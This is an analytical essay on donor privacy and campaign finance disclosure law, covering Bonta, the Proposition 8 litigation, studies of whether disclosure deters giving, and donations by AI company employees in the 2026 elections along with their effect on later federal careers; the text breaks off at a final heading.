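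The biggest recent win for donor privacy is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money there to give the state attorney general an unredacted Schedule B, which names their large donors. Officials said they needed the forms to catch fraud and would keep them confidential. But nearly 2,000 of the forms had ended up on the attorney general's website, and an expert witness found that changing one digit in a web address opened hundreds of thousands of confidential documents. The trial court found no case in which collecting the forms in advance had helped an investigation.

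The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for every charity, not just the two that had sued. It held that exacting scrutiny also requires "narrow tailoring", meaning the government must show why it needs the information when less intrusive options exist. California could have asked for a charity's donors once it had a reason to investigate that charity. Instead it demanded forms from about 60,000 charities a year, mostly for its own convenience. California's promise of confidentiality didn't change the outcome, because people may also fear the state having their names.

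*Bonta* left public disclosure of campaign donors in place, even though a public list exposes people more than a confidential file does. Regulators can investigate fraud without a complete list of donors, but voters can't learn who is paying for a campaign unless someone publishes the names. The Court had accepted informing voters as a valid aim in *Buckley* and *Citizens United*, and it cited both cases in *Bonta* without questioning them. It also said that challengers may still have to prove a risk of harassment when a rule is narrowly tailored to an important interest. Some of the charities' allies treated elections as different. The Proposition 8 Legal Defense Fund, which grew out of a California campaign against same-sex marriage, argued in its brief that charity donors don't owe the public the "civic courage" that elections require.

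The three dissenters thought the ruling might still affect other disclosure laws. Sotomayor wrote that it "marks reporting and disclosure requirements with a bull's-eye", which SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) interpreted as a warning about campaign contributions. The narrow tailoring requirement does give challengers an argument, because naming someone who gave $3 through ActBlue, or publishing any donor's street address, does much less to inform voters than naming someone who gave $1 million to a super PAC.

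### What happened to Proposition 8 donors

Supporters of donor privacy most often cite Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that amended California's constitution to ban same-sex marriage. Committees supporting the measure raised more than $42 million from over 46,000 donors. State law required them to report the name, street address, occupation and employer of anyone who gave more than $100, and the state put the reports online. According to La Raja, the website eightmaps.com then used the data to show donors' names, approximate locations and donation amounts on a Google map.

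The committees sued for an exemption, offering 58 anonymous declarations and many news stories as evidence. *ProtectMarriage.com v. Bowen* (2011), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, describes the incidents at length, and some were serious. The mayor of Fresno and a local pastor received death threats after a rally, and a man who chased someone stealing yard signs was punched and needed 16 stitches. But most of the incidents in the declarations followed public acts, such as putting up a sign or attending a rally, so a private donor list would not have prevented them. The court also found too little evidence linking several of the worst incidents to Proposition 8.

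A smaller number of cases did start with a donation. The artistic director of a Sacramento theater resigned after opponents discovered a $1,000 gift, and the director of the Los Angeles Film Festival resigned over one of $1,500. A restaurant manager left town after protesters came to the restaurant over a $100 gift. One anonymous donor said only his family had known about his gift, so the people who targeted him must have learned of it from the state. He said he was unlikely to give to similar causes again, according to the plaintiffs' summary in Justia's *ProtectMarriage.com v. Bowen*.

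The district court refused the exemption in November 2011. Seven million people had voted for Proposition 8, so its supporters were very different from a party with sixty members. Police had investigated the crimes, no government had harassed the donors, and contributions had kept rising through the most heated part of the campaign. The court thought a movement this large would need evidence of thousands of incidents. It added that the names had been public for almost three years with hardly any new incidents, and the committees' lawyer knew of only one since the election.

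Parts of this reasoning are weak. If a large group must show thousands of incidents, a donor who gets a death threat is less protected because the group has many supporters. Rising contributions show only that new money exceeded any that was lost, so some donors may still have been deterred.

The committees appealed, and in May 2014 the Ninth Circuit's *ProtectMarriage.com v. Bowen* upheld the reporting rules. It also ordered the lower court to vacate its ruling on harassment, so that ruling isn't a precedent, because the donors' names had been online for nearly five years and no court could make them secret again. The judges called this a "mootness Catch-22" and urged trial courts to take great care with early requests for secrecy. The problem is worse than they described, because a group has to win before its donors' names are published, when it has the least evidence of harassment.

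The best-known Proposition 8 donor was Brendan Eich, a co-founder of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He gave $1,000 to support the measure in 2008, and the public record listed Mozilla as his employer. When Mozilla made him chief executive in March 2014, some employees publicly asked him to step down, and the dating site OkCupid urged its visitors to stop using Firefox. He resigned in less than two weeks, a few weeks before the ruling. Mozilla said the decision was his own.

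Eich's departure undercuts the district court's view that the evidence of harm had gone stale after three years, since he left more than five years after the vote. But his case is unusual. The pressure that ended his tenure was mostly lawful speech by employees and users who objected to a leader who had donated to take away a right that some of them valued. A chief executive also represents an organization in a way that an engineer doesn't, so Eich's experience is better evidence of the risks for leaders than for ordinary donors.

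### Whether AI safety donors could win an exemption

On present evidence, a claim for exemption from donor disclosure would almost certainly fail. Public First has raised more than $80 million and supports candidates in both major parties, and losing a few nervous donors would not end it. The 2026 reporting on its donors includes plenty of criticism but no pattern of threats or firings over donations, although donors may have kept such incidents private. Without such a pattern, the claim would fail even for a much smaller group.

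Evidence of hostility from officials would most help a group seeking an exemption from donor disclosure. According to the California district court, every group that had won an exemption had faced some official hostility. Official demands for AI nonprofits' donor lists might count as evidence, but an ordinary investigation is much less hostile than the FBI's treatment of the Socialist Workers Party.

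The exemption also works poorly for the donors with the most to lose. Courts grant it to a whole group, and in the Proposition 8 case the judge asked what an ordinary contributor would face. A retired investor may risk nothing by giving to candidates who support AI safety, but a researcher whose employer opposes those candidates may risk a career, and a test based on the ordinary donor would overlook that risk.

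There is no private way to give $500 to a candidate. A judge might point out that worried donors can already give privately to a 501(c)(4) group, but that only helps those who want to support the cause in general.

### Whether disclosure keeps people from giving

Even if reprisals are rare, fear of them could keep many people from giving. Researchers have looked for this effect in opinion surveys, experiments and contribution records, with conflicting results.

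Dick Carpenter's 2007 survey for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes many disclosure rules, covered voters in six states. More than 80% favored disclosing who funds ballot measure campaigns. But more than half objected to having their own name, address and contribution posted online, and even more objected if the posting would include their employer. These answers show that people dislike being listed themselves, but they don't show that people would stop giving.

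La Raja's experiment came closer to measuring behavior. In a 2011 survey, he asked 1,000 American adults how much they would consider giving to a local candidate who shared their views. One version of the question did not mention disclosure. The other three warned that donors' names appear on the internet for every gift, for gifts over $50, or for gifts over $100. The warnings led some people to say they would give less or nothing, especially those whose family, co-workers or neighbors held different political views. However, the gifts were hypothetical, and only about 250 people would have seen each version.

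Another team tried to run a similar test on real donors during the 2012 congressional campaigns. The team's paper, *Disclosing disclosure* (2014), reports that the experiment never took place because candidates were afraid to tell potential donors that their details would go online. The candidates' refusal is good evidence that fundraisers expect disclosure to deter donors, but fundraisers could be wrong.

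The best evidence comes from Perez-Truglia and Cruces (2017), in *Partisan Interactions*. In May 2012 they sent letters to 91,998 people who had given to a presidential campaign, then used FEC records to see how much each person gave over the next six months. Some letters included instructions for looking up donors on the FEC's website. The researchers told some recipients of these instructions that no other household in the area had received such a letter, and told others that neighboring households had received one too. The second message made it seem more likely that neighbors would look up the recipient.

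The effect depended on who the neighbors were. In areas where 75% of people supported one party, the extra visibility reduced giving by supporters of the other party by 41% and increased giving by supporters of the majority party by 15%. (These estimates adjust for people who threw the letter away unread.)

In a 2016 study of contributions to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008, Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer found that making contributions more visible had almost no deterrent effect. On average, fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving. Small donors and people with unusual political views were no more likely to stop than anyone else.

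The two studies of real gifts conflict less than they seem to. If donors in one of those lopsided areas divide three to one, like their neighbors, and normally give similar amounts, a 15% increase from the majority and a 41% decrease from the minority would nearly cancel out, raising the total by about 1%. Visibility would change who gives without changing the total much, and an average could hide that. Wood and Spencer did look separately at people whose views were unusual for their state, but that isn't the same as disagreeing with one's neighbors.

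The studies also made different comparisons. La Raja compared people who read about disclosure with people who didn't, and some participants may not have known about it before. Perez-Truglia and Cruces studied experienced donors, and in their survey 86% already knew that contributions were public. Both studies of real gifts relied on people who had already given, so they could not count anyone whom disclosure had deterred from ever giving.

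Workplaces might affect donors the way neighborhoods do, though nobody has tested this. If they do, publicity would encourage donations from AI researchers whose colleagues support AI safety candidates and discourage donations from those whose colleagues don't.

This research reveals little about very large donors. The people who received letters had given about $500 on average, and La Raja's highest threshold was $100. The Public First super PACs received 82% of their money through a nonprofit, which suggests that some large donors avoid publicity when they can, though they may have had other reasons to support a group that also lobbies. Disclosure may affect which channel large donors use more than how much they give.

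The case for privacy is stronger for small donors. Someone who gives $250 has little influence, but their public record shows the same personal details as a large donor's, and voters learn much less from it. La Raja (2015) suggests concentrating disclosure on large donors and finding ways to tell voters something useful about the rest without revealing private information.

### Which consequences are a fair price

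Defenders of disclosure reply that people who spend money to influence an election should accept some unpleasantness. Scalia called harsh criticism "a price our people have traditionally been willing to pay for self-governance". Whether it is fair to expect this of donors depends on what happens to them.

Donors spend money to change laws that bind other people, so those people may fairly criticize them. If embarrassment justified secrecy, every controversial campaign could hide its donors, and, as the California district court warned, the public would have the least information about the issues it cared about most.

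Boycotts are lawful too, and the NAACP helped establish the right to organize them. During a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi that began in 1966, activists wrote down the names of Black residents who kept shopping at the stores and read them aloud at meetings. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court protected the peaceful parts of the boycott but not the violence. The NAACP had earlier won the right to keep its own members' names private. The two rulings are consistent because the earlier one restrained a government that demanded names, while *Claiborne* protected private citizens who used names they already had. Still, boycotts can hurt people who never gave anything. In California, opponents of Proposition 8 boycotted some businesses because of their employees' gifts. Such boycotts give employers a reason to discourage staff from donating.

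Job loss is harder to judge, because it can be lawful and still harm the donor far more than the gift benefited anyone. The California district court gave little weight to the Proposition 8 resignations because those donors had chosen to leave, whereas the Socialist Workers had been fired. But a person who resigns under sustained public pressure has little choice. The theater director's $1,000 was about 0.002% of the money behind Proposition 8, so voters learned almost nothing from its disclosure. An applicant turned down for a government job may also never find out that a donation was the reason.

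The disagreement is about how to remedy threats and violence, which nobody in this debate defends. Scalia and the district court relied on the police to deal with them. The police can arrest someone for making a threat, but they can't make a published home address private again. This is a good reason to stop publishing street addresses, which voters don't need, but a weaker reason to hide names.

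Retaliation by the state is the strongest reason for privacy, because the victims may have no one to turn to. Alabama officials wanted the NAACP's membership list, and the FBI wrote to socialists' employers. Confidential filing doesn't solve this, since it still gives the names to the officials donors have reason to fear. The plan by David Sacks's allies to target members of Congress who resist President Trump's AI agenda is ordinary politics. AI politics would start to resemble the Alabama case if officials used donor records to decide whom to audit, investigate or exclude from government contracts.

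## What exposure means for donors who work at AI companies

An engineer's personal gift usually enters the public record with the employer's name beside it. Anyone can then add up the gifts from one company's staff and publish the total, even if the donors never discussed their gifts with each other or with management.

State records can produce the same kind of story. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) opens by noting that lawmakers were weighing new AI safety rules at the time. That is fair to report, but it encourages readers to see a lobbying effort. A total for a company's staff can't show whether there was one, and it includes anyone who gave for reasons unrelated to AI.

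Donations can remain linked to an AI company after the donor leaves. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted about $19,000 from Google DeepMind employees to Scott Wiener's congressional campaign. At least half came from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who publicly resigned in July 2026 over DeepMind's contract with the Pentagon. Turner's gifts still count toward the company's total.

### Who gave, and how much

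Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analyzed direct gifts to campaigns through March 2026. Anthropic employees made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees made 162 worth more than $300,000. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on AI safety.

Anthropic donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors for the $880,000 total, making roughly four gifts each. The average is much higher than the median of $6,500 because a few people gave far more than the rest. The top three gave over $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, almost a third of all the money. The median single gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election.

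Alex Bores had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees by then, and Wiener more than $110,000. The table also includes Mission Local's figures, which run through June.

| | Anthropic employees | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|
| All campaigns, through March 2026 | 302 gifts, over $880,000 | 162 gifts, over $300,000 |
| Bores, through June 2026 | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
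| Wiener, through June 2026 | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |

Most of the later money went to super PACs. Five Anthropic employees gave the Public First super PAC about $2.2 million, and four of them gave nearly all of it in June. Another employee, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores.

A later count on the *Anthropic* page of Transformer's election tracker puts individual gifts from Anthropic staff at $5.29 million, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei. About three-quarters of the total, $3.94 million, came from seven people and went to Public First and Dream NYC. The total also includes a researcher who gave a candidate $500.

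Errors in the records can also create a false impression of donors. Transformer found one person whose $17,500 in donations appeared under OpenAI, although the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. Those donations made up almost 6% of the OpenAI total.

Donation tallies can also mislead readers. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) attributes at least $428,000 to Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer. That includes $14,000 to Wiener's campaign, twice the $7,000 limit for a primary and general election combined. The tally may count the same gifts twice, once from ActBlue's report and once from the campaign's, or it may leave out a refund. A reader who didn't know how these reports work could wrongly conclude that the donor had broken the law.

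### The claim that 99.8% went to Democrats

In March 2026 Breitbart, a conservative news site, ran a headline claiming that Anthropic's "donors" had given 99.8% of $200 million to Democrats. Anthropic employees can account for very little of that sum, though many readers would take "donors" to mean them. Transformer counted $880,000 in employee donations through March, which is under 0.5% of $200 million. Even the later total of $5.29 million, most of which employees gave after the headline appeared, would be under 3%.

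Moynihan (2026) repeated the percentage in a November New York Post column, *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*. The column attributes it to the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, and applies it to donations by Anthropic's "board, founders and employees".

The founders' donations don't seem to account for the difference. Amodei's earlier record includes a $5,000 gift to a Biden committee in 2020, and Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, describes Brown's past giving as sparse. If the $200 million is accurate, nearly all of it must have come from a few people who have been donating to politics for much longer, most likely wealthy board members or investors. Their gifts may have had nothing to do with AI, and they are weak evidence of the politics of Anthropic's staff.

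The percentage was also out of date for employees by the time Moynihan used it. Brown had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and Anthropic employees had given $105,000 to Public First's Republican arm. Together, these gifts equal about 6% of what the staff are known to have given. A weaker version of the claim is still true. The three campaigns that received the most from Anthropic employees were all Democratic (those of Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado), and the Public First super PAC passed most of its money to the network's Democratic arm.

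### Officials who also deal with the employer

An official who dislikes a donor's politics may have power over the donor's company. Anthropic had two serious disputes with the Trump administration in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms on military use of its models. The Commerce Department later imposed export controls on two models and lifted them by the end of June.

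In *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) describes political giving as part of the conflict. In a leaked message to staff, Dario Amodei listed "we haven't donated to Trump" among the real reasons for the administration's hostility, and contrasted this with donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He later apologized for the message's tone, but Kahn thinks his explanation was probably right. Kahn also counts co-founder Daniela Amodei's donation to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign among the reasons Anthropic "started in a hole" with the administration.

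The officials in Kahn's account gave the contract dispute and a security flaw as their reasons for acting against Anthropic. None cited an employee's donation. The company had also hired former Biden officials and campaigned for state AI laws, and the administration had much more to object to in those actions than in engineers' donations to House candidates. Donors therefore face an indirect risk. Critics can use their gifts as evidence that the company is partisan, and any penalty would fall on colleagues who gave nothing.

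Donors who start giving to the other party can still be suspected of serving their company's interests. When Brown began donating to Republicans, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) treated the change as part of Anthropic's attempt to win over the administration. Shultz also searched state databases, which cover races that the FEC doesn't, and found another $5,300 for Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Brown may have changed his political views, but Anthropic had also chosen him to help lead its negotiations with the White House, so readers have good reason to ask whether the gifts served the company. They have much less reason to ask that about an engineer who has no dealings with the government.

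### Managers and colleagues

Both companies have told their staff they may donate. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a February memo that they could support whomever they liked, as Gold reported for CNN. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) repeated the policy in June and added that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

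It is easier to believe that Anthropic's ordinary employees give independently of the company than that its leaders do. Amodei's $1 million gift to a Public First super PAC may have been entirely his own decision, but he is the chief executive and the company was already funding the same cause, so he can't expect outsiders to see his gift as separate from the company's.

At OpenAI, the same principle had to cover both the president and employees who were funding the opposing side. Brockman said he supported the super PAC Leading the Future in a "personal capacity". The group had announced that he and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the super PAC told The New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did.

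Meanwhile, OpenAI staff were objecting to the super PAC, and they questioned Lehane about it at a meeting in May. On May 28, Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, criticized a requirement for outside audits in an Illinois bill. The same day, Brockman said the money for Leading the Future came from him and his wife, not from OpenAI, according to Gizmodo. On June 1, OpenAI published its statement that no outside political group spoke for it. About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI, and that the couple had no plans to give more "at this time".

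The headline of *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives the staff full credit. They probably deserve much of it, since Brockman wrote that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company. But the second gift was already late by April, before the May meeting, and Brockman had also said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The staff revolt may have ended a plan he already had doubts about.

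OpenAI was also less separate from the super PAC than the phrase "personal capacity" suggests. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a company spokesperson acknowledged that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but said he had no current involvement. Leading the Future has said that OpenAI never funded it and that two outside strategists make all its decisions.

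By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had gone beyond criticism and given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, whose super PAC was partly a response to Brockman's network. Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of that and told WIRED the decision had been "easy". The two employees named in the group's first FEC report supplied $205,000, more than a quarter of its receipts through June.

Public records may put more pressure on employees who hold the minority view. Leading the Future's reports list no rank-and-file OpenAI staff among its donors. Perhaps few of them agree with the group, or those who do don't want their colleagues to know. If publicity affects donors at work as it does in their neighborhoods, the records make the staff look more united than they are.

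### Whether employees are buying an advantage

Opponents can also point to donors' listed employers to argue that the donors are serving their own interests. In debates before New York's June primary, Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). Bores replied that the fight was between ideologies, not companies.

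The donation records support Bores on this point. Employees of competing companies gave to the same candidates, which we wouldn't expect if they were trying to help their own company beat a rival. Donors at Anthropic and OpenAI gave Bores and Wiener similar amounts per person, between about $5,300 and $5,900 on average. Transformer also lists Wiener, Bores and Rutinel as the top three recipients of Google employees' donations, the same three as at Anthropic.

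An interest that all these companies share is harder to rule out. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it promotes fear of AI to get rules that suit itself. JD Vance, then a senator, warned in 2024 that premature regulation could entrench the largest technology companies. If they are right, employees of every leading developer could profit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But the RAISE Act puts its main duties on the largest developers, so the donors' own employers would bear most of the cost.

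Employees who own stock have a conflict of interest, whatever their motives. By June 2026, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone with $10 million of its stock would gain $100,000 if a new law raised the company's value by 1%, and lose the same amount if the law lowered it by 1%. It isn't obvious which is more likely, because safety rules cost money but could also help a company that presents itself as careful. Voters can't see how much stock a donor owns, but the employer listed on a donation record at least gives them a reason to ask.

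### Whether anyone has suffered for a donation

There is no publicly known case of an AI company disciplining an employee over a political donation, or of an employee facing harassment because of one. The closest event is OpenAI's firing of three employees in the fall of 2026, which neither side attributes to donations. The employees say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, and OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

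The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that donating is safe. An employee may never learn why a promotion went to someone else, and a person who receives threats may keep quiet to avoid more publicity. Whatever the real reason for the firings, they could also make other employees more cautious about donating.

Still, Cerón Uribe's experience is encouraging. He gave $400,000 to super PACs that opposed candidates backed by his company's president or worked against the president's influence, and national news outlets reported it. Three months later, in October, Curi still identified him as an OpenAI researcher. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

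Scarce skills probably protect these donors more than company policy does. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given those researchers great leverage over their employers. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that such donors "presumably have job security". A recruiter or office manager at the same company lacks that leverage, but FEC reports would list their employer in the same way.

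### Giving without the employer's name

Employees can keep their name and employer out of public filings by giving to a 501(c)(4) group such as Public First Action. Brad Carson, the group's co-founder, says some employees of Anthropic's competitors have done this. These donors can't direct their money to a particular candidate's campaign, and they give up the chance to take a public stand. The gifts from OpenAI staff to Guardrails Alliance drew attention because the public could see that people who study AI's risks were opposing their company's president. Anonymous gifts of the same size would have paid for the same ads, but the public wouldn't have known about that opposition.

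Keeping employees' donations private can also increase suspicion of their employers, because outsiders tend to attribute other people's donations to Anthropic, the group's best-known donor.

An employee-funded PAC changes donors' exposure in a different way. Anthropic announced AnthroPAC in April 2026. Employees can contribute up to $5,000 a year each, voluntarily, and the PAC chooses which candidates to support. It had raised $119,019 when Transformer first reported on it, and a later count put the total at $360,074, from 384 gifts averaging about $940. Transformer expected the PAC to give to both parties.

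AnthroPAC's reports must still name anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. But when the PAC gives to a candidate, the candidate's report lists the PAC as the donor, and nobody can tell which employee's money paid for the gift. This protects employees from being linked to a particular politician, but it also lets the PAC spend their money on someone they may dislike. It also ties the company more closely to each gift, because the company's name is part of the PAC's. OpenAI said in June that it had no employee-funded PAC and promised to be transparent if that changed.

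A PAC is also a poor substitute for direct giving. It can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, whereas 45 Anthropic employees gave Bores $254,000 under their own names.

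## Political donations and later careers in government

An AI researcher who donates to a congressional candidate may apply for a federal job years later, and whoever screens the application can look up the donation in minutes. Many people in AI safety would support a politician of either party who takes the risks seriously, but an official checking for loyalty may see only a donation to the other party. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a 2025 post on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, tries to identify who should worry about this. Its writer, who has a technical background, wanted to help people who would otherwise be too nervous to donate.

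### Which jobs a donation could affect

The risk is greatest for political appointees, who usually leave when the administration that chose them does. According to the post, there are about 4,000 of these jobs, including agency heads and senior advisers, and very few involve AI safety. The Presidential Personnel Office vets candidates for loyalty, and the writer thinks it looks more closely at donations than at old public statements, which are harder to find. The writer heard about someone who lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier.

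Civil servants, by contrast, normally stay on when the presidency changes hands. They hold about 2.4 million jobs, and the writer had not heard a similar story about any of them. The writer estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20% harder to join the civil service under President Trump. The effect is probably smaller for engineers and larger for leaders.

Donors can't easily offset an old gift by supporting the other party. According to the post, they would probably need a convincing story about a change of heart, no earlier party switch, and gifts to the new party about five times as large. Gifts to Republicans who have opposed Trump can also count against an applicant.

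The evidence is mostly interviews and anecdotes. The writer talked to about seven people who work in policy and relied on one trusted federal employee for the claim about engineers. The 20% figure is a personal estimate, not based on comparing applicants who had donated with similar applicants who hadn't. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether the same threshold was too high or too low. The writer took this as a sign of having balanced their views, but it may mean that nobody knows where the threshold should be. The anecdotes could overstate the risk, because people retell stories about lost jobs, or understate it, because many rejected applicants never learn the reason.

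In a recent public case, a candidate reportedly lost a government post because of a former employer rather than a donation. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. In April 2026, it replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

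The forum post names CAISI as a place where technical people might want to work. It also warns that a public link to AI safety or effective altruism may now be a bigger barrier to government work than party affiliation. Burns's case fits that warning, but Anthropic was in its own dispute with the administration, so other AI safety researchers might not have met the same resistance.

### Advice for different career plans

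The post turns these impressions into rules.

| Donor's situation | Advice |
|---|---|
| Would give less than $500 a year | Don't bother |
| Could only work with one party | Give only to that party |
| Seriously considering a policy career and open to a Republican administration, or in college and undecided | Don't give, with one exception for large donors |
| Not planning a policy career, but an exceptionally good fit for a Republican administration | Don't give to Democrats |
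| Expects to take a finance job that restricts political gifts, or to be a nonpartisan public intellectual | Don't give |

The exception covers people who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and don't want a political appointment under a Democratic president. According to the post, they should give only to Republicans.

The post offers a quiz to identify exceptionally good fits, with a threshold of 11 points. A security clearance adds 4 points and willingness to work in the Trump administration adds 3. Past gifts to Democrats can subtract up to 5 points, and visible ties to AI safety or effective altruism up to 3. Past donors are therefore less likely to reach the threshold at which the post tells them to stop donating. This makes sense if their earlier gifts have already done most of the damage to their chances.

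The scoring is arbitrary, as the writer more or less admits by calling the exercise "kind of silly". But it makes people consider how likely they are to work in government, instead of treating even a remote chance of it as a reason never to donate.

### Why very small gifts are the worst bargain

Another forum post, *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, cites several people in AI governance who said that people had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs with gifts of under $10. A gift that small hardly helps the candidate, but if it goes through ActBlue, the donor's name still becomes public. One commenter thought the threshold should probably be much higher than $100 for people actively pursuing policy careers.

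Eric Neyman, who wrote online appeals for Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, gave similar advice. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), he told AI safety researchers who had not recently donated to Democrats that even $250 was not worth the harm to their careers, and that they should give either a lot or nothing.

Neyman's post also includes a model of the costs and benefits, which makes it possible to compare a $5 gift with a $7,000 one. Consider a technical researcher who has never donated to Democrats. Every number in this list is an assumption:

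- There is a 5% chance that the researcher will seek a federal job.
- There is a 50% chance that the current administration or a later one will discriminate over donations.
- If it does, there is a 20% chance that the gift will cost the researcher a job they would otherwise have got.
- Having the researcher in government would do 2% as much good as electing Bores.
- Each $85,000 donated on the first day of the campaign raises Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point.
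- A $5 gift is as likely to cost the researcher a job as a $7,000 gift.

The first five come from Neyman, who said he was very uncertain about the calculation. The last is based on a literal reading of the claim that even tiny gifts matter.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives a 0.5% chance that the donation prevents the researcher from getting a job. Since the job is worth 2% as much as a Bores victory, the expected loss equals lowering Bores's chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points.

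| | $5 gift | $7,000 gift |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Bores's chance of winning | 0.00006 points | 0.08 points |
| Career cost, in the same units | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| Result | Cost is about 170 times the benefit | Benefit is about 8 times the cost |

Under these assumptions, a gift has to be about $850 before it does more good than harm. Even if the $5 gift is only a tenth as likely as assumed to lose the researcher a job, its expected harm is still 17 times its benefit.

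The result for large gifts is much less secure. If a governance researcher has a 30% chance of seeking a federal job and a 40% chance of losing it over the gift, the career harm rises to 0.12 points, so even a $7,000 gift isn't worth making. The model also omits the donor's own loss of a job they wanted, which Neyman left for donors to weigh.

Neyman probably overestimated the effect of an extra donation in this race. He expected Leading the Future to spend about $2 million if it attacked Bores, but it spent about four times as much, and Public First spent even more to support him. If each donated dollar did only a quarter as much as he assumed, the technical researcher would have to give about $3,400 to break even. Bores's defeat doesn't by itself discredit the model, because Neyman gave him only a 20% chance of winning. Even though Bores lost, having donated to him still reduces his donors'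 chances of getting government jobs.

Small donors can usually keep their names out of public records by mailing the campaign a check instead of using ActBlue. Larger donors can give privately to a 501(c)(4) group, but the career-cost post estimates that this is usually less than a fifth as effective at helping a particular candidate.

### What the law says about political screening

It is illegal to reject an applicant for most civil service jobs because of a political donation. Section 2302 of Title 5 of the US Code prohibits agencies from discriminating based on political affiliation or retaliating for political activity, and the Office of Special Counsel investigates violations. The law excludes jobs of a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character, so presidents can choose political appointees for their loyalty.

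Trump has moved some career jobs into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which relies on that exclusion. He created it in 2020 as Schedule F, President Biden abolished it, and Trump revived it in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule in February 2026, when officials expected it to cover about 50,000 employees (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026). In June, Trump signed an order that moved the first 8,000 or so (Hsu, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, 2026).

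People in these jobs can no longer appeal a firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. The hiring rules have changed less. In *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, OPM director Kupor (2026) told agencies to keep advertising the jobs publicly and filling them on merit. He also wrote that Trump's order forbids political discrimination and bars agencies from demanding pledges of loyalty to the president.

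The weak point of the ban on political discrimination in policy-influencing jobs is enforcement. Section 2302 expressly excludes these jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), so the ban rests on the president's order and on policies that each agency writes. An applicant who suspected they were rejected because of a donation might have to complain to the agency that rejected them. A later president could also revoke the order without Congress.

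The Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonpartisan nonprofit, warned that the administration could use the category to replace experts with political supporters. OPM answers that the rule explicitly prohibits loyalty tests and that it will review what agencies do. OPM says it made the change because supervisors find it very hard to remove employees who perform badly. That may be true, but a reason to make firing easier doesn't give applicants a reason to trust an agency to police its own hiring.

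The career-cost post described these jobs as lacking the traditional protections against partisan screening. That is roughly right about enforcement, but the post omits that such screening is still formally banned. Its figure of about 50,000 jobs is far above the number moved in June, although Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert by August. Wagner (2026) reported in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that the administration has published little about which jobs it moved. A researcher may therefore struggle to find out whether a particular job is affected.

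### The case against too much caution

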